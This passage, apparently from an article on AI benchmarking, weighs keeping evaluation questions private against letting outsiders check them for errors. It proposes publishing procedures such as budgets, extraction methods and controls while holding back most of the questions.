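Keeping the questions private makes it harder to train for a test, and Artificial Analysis now builds most of its index from private datasets. But outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes. Jackson and colleagues compromise by publishing some of theirs. Evaluators could publish their budgets, extraction methods and controls in full while holding back most of the questions, so that others could repeat the procedure with their own questions.
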